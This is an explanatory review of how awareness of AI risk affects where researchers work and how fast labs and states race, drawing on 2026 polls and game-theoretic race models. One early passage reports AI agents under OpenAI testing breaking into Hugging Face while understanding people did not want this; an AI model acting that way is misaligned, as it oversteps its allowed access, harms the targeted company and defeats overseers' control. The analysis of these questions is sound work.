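# Whether awareness of AI risk changes where researchers work and how hard laboratories and states race

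## What the question asks and why it is hard to answer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These frontier laboratories compete for customers, investors and staff, and the United States and China compete through them. Many of the people who build the systems believe that AI could do great harm, and some think it could cause human extinction. They have said so in open letters, testimony to legislators and public resignations.

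People disagree about whether such warnings make AI safer. Some argue that people who understand the danger avoid the work or do it more slowly. Others argue that hearing AI may be powerful enough to destroy the world also convinces people that it is powerful, so they hurry to build it first. Both are claims about cause and effect, and examples of each are easy to find.

### Three kinds of news and four audiences

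"Awareness of AI risk" covers several kinds of information. Capability news is information that AI systems can do more than people believed, such as a record score on a mathematics test. Danger news is information that AI systems may cause serious harm, up to human extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes an example, an open letter of July 2026 that called for control over the pace of AI development. News about rivals is information about how far along a competing laboratory or state is.

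Many events make people aware of both the dangers of AI and its capabilities. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that transcripts showed the agents understood they were doing what people did not want and went ahead anyway. A safety researcher learns that a leading company could not contain its own systems. An engineer at a competing firm learns that agents can now carry out an intrusion together, and may want to have such agents too.

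News of AI risk reaches four audiences with different powers. Researchers choose whom to work for, executives set budgets and release dates, and officials write rules and hand out public money. The public has little direct control over these decisions and influences them mostly through officials. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, for example, opens at a field hockey game in September 2026, where two parents asked Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose daughter was playing, what was going on with AI.

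The outcomes to explain are researchers' moves between employers, the founding of new laboratories, the speed of AI development, the effort that goes into safety, and state policy. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety effort, than a laboratory or state would if it feared no rival. Pacing means deliberately keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up.

Awareness of AI risk can affect racing directly, when executives or officials learn of the risk and change their plans. It can also affect racing indirectly, when researchers respond by changing employer, leaving the field or founding a company, which shifts the balance of ability between laboratories. These moves can work against what the researchers intended. A researcher who leaves a careless company for a careful one may slow the careless company down, but may also help the careful one become another serious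 competitor.

### Information hazards and equilibrium

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* gives terms for describing warnings that backfire. An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a reader who learns that nuclear fission could power a bomb knows where to start. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that were already available.

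News of an AI capability can act as an idea hazard. Once one laboratory shows that a method works, its competitors know it is worth funding, even if they never see the code. Warnings about AI can act as an attention hazard, since a minister who had ignored AI may conclude from talk of extinction that the country needs its own. Bostrom's "Information Hazards" classifies these effects but does not estimate how often they occur with AI. Judging whether a warning was harmful on balance also requires counting any caution it produced.

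In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Two laboratories may both race even if each would prefer that both slow down, because whichever slows alone falls behind. They leave this equilibrium only if they slow down together or their incentives change.

Companies appear to see their own position this way. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes a shared dilemma in which laboratories risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press on. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first"; they reason that no rival would be as responsible. If that is right, an executive can fully believe a warning and keep building, so continued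 racing is weak evidence that the people doing it are unaware or insincere.

### How aware and worried the public is

Americans had grown more uneasy about AI well before September 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll that March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, an 11% increase on April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April to pick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

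How many people say they fear extinction depends heavily on the question they are asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from before the September news. Politico began polling 2,064 adults days after Coxon's resignation, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures. Two later polls were Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

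| Poll, 2026 | View of the respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Blaze Media on Politico, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Same poll | The risk is at least significant | 37% |
| Same poll | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
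| The Pulse of NH on ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Politico's figures alone can support a headline about a frightened majority, as in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), or one about a convinced sixth of the country. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) had warned in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field, that framing, sampling and timing all affect such results. The rise from 27% in June to 33% in October does not show a trend, because the polls asked different questions ("likely" and "high risk") and the June poll covered only registered voters.

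Many people also fear AI without making it a priority. In Jain's survey, just 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, where respondents placed AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through years of prominent warnings. The paper also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, behind jobs and children. It offered three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover.

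Public attention to AI risk then "surged" in the days after Coxon's post, and calls for a slowdown from company chiefs added to it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on these risks. *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, published by Understanding AI, reports that the post passed 170 million views within about a week. A view count is little evidence of who read or believed the post, but other measures also suggest that attention rose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that closed on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times. The pollster David Shor, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, said that the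 importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Opinion moved much less than attention. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share seeing harm in daily life was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share seeing a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but the sampling error is nearly three points either way, so the rise may be chance. Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so party politics probably shapes who becomes alarmed.

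Public opinion on racing is hard to reconcile, and an official could cite it to support either slowing down or racing ahead. Respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll chose safe, responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world by 73% to 23%. In a CBS poll the same week, most respondents wanted development to slow, yet most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

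### The obstacles to inference

Growing AI capability drives both worry and competition. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, had raised the stakes before Coxon wrote anything. Earlier resignations support his argument. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's message was much like theirs but came at a very different moment. The same advances that frighten the public also increase what every laboratory stands to gain, so worry and racing would rise together even if neither affected the other.

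Comparing worry about AI risk with racing over time can get even the direction of worry's effect wrong. Suppose worry *W* depends on AI capability *C* and unrelated noise *u*, so that *W = aC + u*, and racing *R* depends on both capability and worry, so that *R = bC + cW + v*, where *v* is also noise. The effect of worry on racing is *c*, but regressing *R* on *W* over time without controlling for *C* gives *c + ab·Var(C)/Var(W)*. If *a = b = 1* and *C* and *u* have equal variance, the added term is one half. If worry actually slows racing, with *c = −0.3*, the estimate is +0.2, and worry appears to speed up racing.

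To get round this, researchers need news that varies for reasons unrelated to capability, which random assignment provides. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to material on different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Such a trial isolates the effect of the message, but it measures what ordinary people say they would do, and Dreksler and colleagues caution that attitudes do not translate directly into action. No one has run a comparable experiment on chief executives with billions at stake. Researchers can also ask similar samples the same question just before and just after an announcement, when capability has had little time to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put a core set of AI questions to probability-based samples of about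 1,300 Americans in February–March and again in June–July, which could serve as a baseline for September. But the resignation, a new OpenAI model and the slowdown calls all came in September, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects.

People who resign choose which reasons to give. A departing employee may be tired, passed over or leaving for a better offer, and "safety" sounds more dignified than any of these. There is also little record of worried people who stay, because laboratories discourage current staff from discussing extinction risk, according to thezvi. Companies' own warnings are hard to interpret too. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that favour incumbents. If so, competition would be producing the warnings. Sacrifices are better evidence than statements, so Coxon's departure two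 months before his equity vested, which he disclosed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), counts for more than his post does. Anonymous surveys that ask researchers about risk before anyone moves, matched with employment records for everybody who later leaves or stays, would be better still.

Laboratories replace researchers who leave, so a resignation may not change how fast a laboratory works. It may even reduce safety effort if the replacements are less worried about AI risk. Counting departures cannot settle either question, but it would help to know how long each post stayed empty, who filled it, whether the project was delayed, and how many people on the team still worked on safety a year later. Departures for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as illness or an expired visa, would be especially useful because they show the effect of losing one person without also signalling trouble inside the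 company.

Finally, the effect of a warning is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), and nobody can observe a 2026 in which AI advanced just as fast but nobody warned about the risks. The closest substitute is to compare companies or countries that received the same news at different times, but there are only a few frontier laboratories and they watch one another constantly, so news that reaches one soon affects the rest. Internal documents and forecasts written before an event can show what a company had planned to do anyway. Formal models construct the counterfactual by assumption. The modeller changes what the players know, holds everything else fixed and works out what each would then do. The result is only as good as the assumed payoffs, but it can show whether, and under what conditions, more information could make a race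 more dangerous.

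## What race models say when rivals learn each other's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how the care that competing AI teams take depends on whether they know how capable their rivals are. More knowledge generally makes a disaster more likely in the model, which the paper calls an information hazard. Some of its conclusions change in later models that relax its assumptions.

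### A race that the highest score always wins

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level, since its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

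A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* = 5, most differences in ability are too large for a less able team to make up by being careless. If *µ* = 0.5, even the least able team can beat the most able one by being sufficiently less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets *µ* as how hard it is to build the AI relative to how hard it is to make it fully safe.

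Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, first assuming that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They defended this assumption by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is *esε*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has raised the chance of disaster by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

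With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* and nobody else's. The same balancing gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). More capable teams take more precautions, because they will probably win without cutting corners.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the outcome depends on the leader's advantage *Δ* over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these payoffs are equal, at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%, however capable the two teams are.

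In all three cases safety cannot exceed 1, so any larger result means complete safety. Averaging over every possible draw of capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. For two teams:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this is always so in their model. A team has no special reason to take extra risks if it does not know it is weak, and no reason to panic if it does not know that a rival is close.

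The order of the other two columns changes between the rows. When ability matters a lot, as in the first row, privacy is safer. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µⁿ* as *µ* grows. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever a single rival is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/*µ*. In the first row, the leader needs a lead of one point to be completely safe, and its lead is smaller than that three times out of four.

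In the second row, cutting corners can win the race for almost anyone, and the teams are only half as hostile. The formulas show why openness now helps. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so it rises quickly as enmity falls. With private information, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + *e*(*n* − 1), which never drops below 1. Even with almost no enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 then chooses a safety level of only about 0.5. It hardly minds losing to a careful rival, but it knows that weaker teams have cut more corners, and it would rather win than let one of them win, much as Coxon said of Anthropic's staff. Public information removes this fear, because a second team with little enmity can see that the leader is ahead and being careful, and lets it win. Under these formulas, public information is safer than private for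 any number of teams when *µ* is no greater than *e* and *e* is below 1.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy can interfere with building the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

### Adding teams

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With no information, each team's chance of winning falls as *n* rises, so it has less to lose by adding risk to its own victory. With public information, more teams means that somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. Private information is different, as the formulas show for an enmity of 0.5:

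| Risk of disaster | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 5 | Five teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Public information | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *µ* = 5 and capabilities are private, going from two teams to five lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is rarely weak. This exception depends on secrecy, since the risk rises to 22% if the five teams learn each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues warned that splitting up a team would help only if the new teams could not recall each other's capabilities.

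The newer paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it into speed, because each firm tries to outpace the rest. The model therefore supports the usual conclusion, also reached by the earlier paper, that fewer competitors are better. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can improve safety, because they then have enough for both speed and safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the best policy may combine limiting the number of competitors with supporting those that remain.

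In these models, a safety-minded researcher who founds a new laboratory adds a competitor, possibly a close one, and this makes the other laboratories less careful, even if the new one would itself take fewer risks to win. The model in Armstrong et al. can't be used to weigh the new laboratory's greater care against the others' reduced care, because its teams all have the same enmity and differ only in capability.

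### Letting luck decide part of the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this too strong an assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker group sometimes gets there first. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. The payoffs are the same as before, and each state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety. But state *i* now beats state *j* with probability

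exp(*mkᵢ*) / [exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)].

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance turns into victory. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance of winning regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the same as Armstrong's. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when researchers are improving an established technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a later model of whether countries would accept a moratorium, uses the same kind of curve.

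The simplest case is two equally capable states that know each other's capabilities. If one of them cuts its safety by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *mε*/4. As before, winning is worth *es* more than losing. The extra risk matters only if the state would have won anyway, which happens half the time. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*). At an enmity of *e* = 0.9, both states are completely safe when *m* = 2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 when *m* = 6 and 0.11 when *m* = 20.

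Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. When states learn that their capabilities are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by cutting corners on safety, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. When they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. Disclosure raises the average risk if the second effect is larger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Armstrong's formulas give a risk of 49% at those values whether capabilities are private or public, so any difference in risk between the two cases must come from luck. Public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier above 6.

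The reason is that open rivals respond to decisiveness much more strongly than secretive ones do. When two states know that they are level, a fall in *m* quickly makes corner-cutting pointless, and both become safer. A weak state that cannot see its rival knows only that it is probably behind, so it keeps taking risks at values of *m* where matched, visible rivals would have stopped. Luck also gives this careless state more chances to win. The private race therefore stays dangerous for longer as decisiveness falls.

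Openness does harm when a small lead settles the race, the rivals have a lot to lose from each other's success, and ability varies widely enough that rivals with private information would usually have been careful. High decisiveness alone is not enough, since the earlier example with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5 is a perfectly decisive race in which public information is still safer than private. The threshold of 6 applies to only one pair of values for *µ* and *e*, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

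News of a rival's capabilities can also change what competitors believe about decisiveness, because a successful demonstration both shows how far the leader has got and makes further investment look more certain to pay off. Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of American GDP. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risk in the same way, because states would sacrifice safety in a race they wrongly thought decisive.

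### What the historical cases can support

The paper also tests its account of disclosure against four historical races, two of which fit reasonably well. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead but within reach, so the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the paper's example of a wide gap that everyone can see. Argentina and Brazil could have tried to build weapons, but they stayed out of a race they knew they would lose.

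The missile race of the 1950s is weaker evidence. Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States therefore raced as a state does when it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's capabilities. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false belief may have started the programme, but something else kept it going through nearly all of the build-up.

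The paper's example of a small, hidden gap with a capable leader is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. But South Africa does not seem to have been close to either superpower in capability. A simpler explanation is that its rivals did not react because they did not know how far it had got. This supports the idea that secrecy can prevent a race, but provides little evidence about the effect of the gap's size.

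The authors chose all four cases to illustrate the model, and these also differed in several other ways. The cases make the mechanisms plausible but cannot show how often each one operates.

### When the laggard can wait

In the models discussed so far, each team makes one choice and the race ends. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race that continues over many periods and found that closeness between rivals can make it safer.

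In one race model, two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge carries the full risk of disaster, and deploying one level below the limit is safer. The exception is a state at level 3, which has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster.

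A state at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 can deploy its crude technology now and take the full risk, or wait until it reaches level 2 and deploy something equally powerful and much safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, reaching level 2 cuts the risk per attempt from 11% to 1%. But the rival may win while the state waits. The lagging state deploys its crude technology when enmity, multiplied by the chance that this technology ends the race, passes a threshold. In that case, catching up lowers the overall risk because the state no longer needs to deploy the crude version.

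When enmity is moderate or the crude technology is nearly useless, the laggard waits. In that case, catching up raises the risk because both states may deploy something imperfect. At still lower enmity, neither deploys anything until it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore concludes that the most dangerous rival is a hostile laggard close enough to win by cutting corners. Such a rival can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may want to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

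Armstrong's model supports the opposite advice about a narrow lead, because the two models differ in how a laggard can win. Armstrong's laggard has to beat the leader's score, which is easiest when the gap is small. Stafford's laggard can win from behind if the leader has not yet succeeded, and a state that has caught up has a safer option than it had before. The models show that a laggard can rationally give up, release something untested or keep working. For a real race, it would help to know which of these a laboratory would do if it fell six months behind.

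The results vary in the same way with three states. One leader with two laggards is safest at low enmity, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and crude technology works well. Between these conditions, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

In the model, partial improvements in safety can also make disaster more likely. In one low-enmity example, both states are cautious if deploying at the limit of their knowledge carries a risk above about 20%. If research reduces that risk to just under 17%, both deploy at the limit every time, and the total risk of disaster rises. Further reductions then lower the total risk, because both states are already deploying at the limit.

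### Where real laboratories differ

These models leave out the idea hazard in capability news, because in them learning about a rival's capability does not make a team more capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as fixed because they think technology races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. AI companies, however, can raise money, buy chips and hire each other's staff during a race. A disclosure that reveals a wide gap might calm the laggard in the model but help it close the gap in reality.

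Laboratories also release one system after another rather than racing to a single finish line, and several companies deploy systems with similar abilities, so a company that is losing could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this by letting the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and chooses less safety. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states with no information choose 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (where neither level reaches the maximum of 1). The basic models, which count only the winner's precautions, are therefore probably too optimistic about AI in this respect.

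These models may overstate how much safety work holds a laboratory back. Armstrong and Emery-Xu both subtract safety from performance point for point. But a laboratory that makes its systems more reliable may also sell more of them, in which case some safety work would not set it back in the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off need not be linear and that the effect of a given safety measure is uncertain. This uncertainty could make a cautious state spend less on safety, because the benefit is harder to count on.

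All three models also take what the players know as given, though real rivals can change it. Khrushchev chose to bluff, and Soviet spies probably brought forward the Soviet bomb by a year or two. AI companies publish flattering test results and keep unreleased systems secret, so each knows something about the others but rarely their best current work. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay between internal and public capabilities, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

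Enmity is also hard to observe. Two companies that call each other reckless may have little enmity in the models' sense, since each might be content to see the other win safely. In that case, they are arguing about how careful the other would be. Better information about a rival's precautions could calm that argument, but players in these models infer a rival's safety from its capability and incentives, so they never inspect it and find it more careful than expected.

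Armstrong's model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its risk figures are not forecasts. Anyone who thinks the danger is smaller would get lower figures throughout. The ranking of scenarios by risk is more useful than the percentages, but it also changes with enmity, decisiveness and the importance of ability, and no one has estimated these factors for the frontier laboratories.

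The information in these models concerns capability. The players already know and agree on how likely a disaster is at each level of safety and how bad it would be, so they would learn nothing new from an extinction warning. To study the effect of such warnings, a model has to let players be uncertain about the danger or change their estimate of it.

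## What race models and an experiment say when the danger is known

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety research to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published later that month, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. Both firms know how dangerous the race is, and whether they can hold back depends on the level of danger.

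### Two firms and a shared hazard

Each firm in the model chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research determines how much capability anyone can handle safely, and this limit rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the limit. Once either firm passes it, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate *λ* is the chance of disaster per year, given that none has happened yet.

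A year of full-speed work by one firm raises its own profit by a proportion *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion *β*. If both race at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace themselves by moving exactly as fast as the safety limit, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but the firms take no risk.

The arithmetic is easiest when the hazard, *λ*, is the same everywhere above the limit. Suppose *α* − *β* = 0.10, *g* = 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 5% a year, so their future profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times the current year's. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but they may lose everything at any time. That risk has the same effect as adding *λ* to the discount rate, so their future profits are worth 1/(0.15 + *λ* − 0.10) times the current year's. At a hazard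 of 2% a year, this multiple is 14.3 and both firms are better off racing. At 10% it is 6.7 and both are better off pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 5%, which is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

But racing doesn't have to stop at that point. Suppose the hazard is 10%, the firms are level at the safety limit, and one of them is certain to race. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the other firm can't reduce it by slowing down alone. With *α* = 0.30 and *β* = 0.20, a firm that paced itself while its rival raced would lose 5% of its profits each year and still face the full hazard. Its future profits would be worth 3.3, compared with 6.7 if it raced too. Each firm therefore races because the other does, although each would prefer that both paced.

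The main theorem of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a second cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, above which always racing is no longer an equilibrium. This cutoff comes from the position of a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety limit. Such a firm can pace itself until its rival catches up, and nobody runs any risk in the meantime. Each year of this saves it a hazard of *λ* and costs it (1 − *g*)*α* in profit, so above the cutoff it gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 5% and 15%:

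| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategy can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Either |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing only |

The last column compares only these two strategies, and the theorem does not rule out more complicated ones. In the general version of the model, the hazard can also grow as capability moves further beyond the limit. The cutoffs are then the same, except that an average called the effective hazard replaces *λ*.

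When safety research is faster, firms give up less by pacing, so both cutoffs fall. At *g* = 0.8 they would be 2% and 6%. But real laboratories, unlike the firms in the model, do not know *g*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### What a warning would change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard from the start and never learn anything new about it. News of danger could be interpreted as an increase in the hazard that both firms believe they face. The paper doesn't analyse this interpretation, but it leads to some definite predictions.

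In the model, the effect of a warning depends on what the firms believed before. A warning that raises the believed hazard from 2% to 4% changes nothing, because racing is the only equilibrium at both levels. A rise from 2% to 10% makes pacing possible, but the firms may keep racing unless something else gets them to slow down together. A rise to 20% rules out a race in which both firms always go at full speed. Someone who looked for an effect after a modest warning might find none and wrongly conclude that executives do not respond to danger.

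In the middle range, the firms can deter each other from speeding up with a threat. Both pace until one speeds up, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because racing forever is itself an equilibrium, so it works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Each firm must also know that the other believes the warning and understands the threat.

A warning also seldom comes without news about capabilities. Suppose an incident with a powerful new system convinces both firms that the hazard is 6% rather than 4%. That would be enough to make pacing possible if their profit expectations stayed the same. But if the incident also convinces them that such systems are more profitable, raising *α* − *β* from 0.10 to 0.14, the lower cutoff moves from 5% to 7%, and racing is still the only equilibrium even though both firms now see more danger. Both of the popular claims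 about warnings can therefore be true in the same model, depending on whether the news changes beliefs more about danger or about profit.

Warnings that safety research has fallen far behind can lead firms to race instead of pausing. A firm already beyond the safety limit stays in danger during a pause, because its existing systems remain unsafe until research catches up. Under the formulas, when the firms are level and the hazard is 10%, a joint pause is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 3.2 years. If both firms learned that the wait would be five years, they would race. Warnings of a greater hazard have the opposite effect, since at 20% the firms would accept a wait of up to 5.2 years.

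In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms respond more smoothly to danger. Each firm chooses only when to stop permanently, the hazard rises with capability, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from continuing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, doubling the initial hazard halves this maximum capability, from about 3.5 units to 1.7, and doubling it again makes both firms stop immediately. A small warning may therefore have a small effect if laboratories are deciding how far to go, but none if they are deciding how fast.

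In these models, firms lose only their own future profit in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. So a warning could help sustain pacing by convincing executives that a disaster would kill people as well as end their business, even if it didn't change anyone's estimate of the hazard.

### When only one laboratory believes it

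The models above assume the firms agree about the danger, but real laboratories disagree. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 20% and the other at 2%. The less worried firm races because it expects to do better by racing than by slowing down, even if its rival cooperates. If the two are level, the more worried firm can't make itself any safer by slowing down, so it races too, however high it thinks the hazard is.

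The believer's warning matters only if the believer is ahead. With a lead of one year of full-speed work and *g* = 0.5, it could keep to the safety limit for two years before the sceptic caught up. It would then be racing again, without its lead. Persuading the firm in front is therefore more useful than persuading the one behind, but it mostly gives more time to persuade the other.

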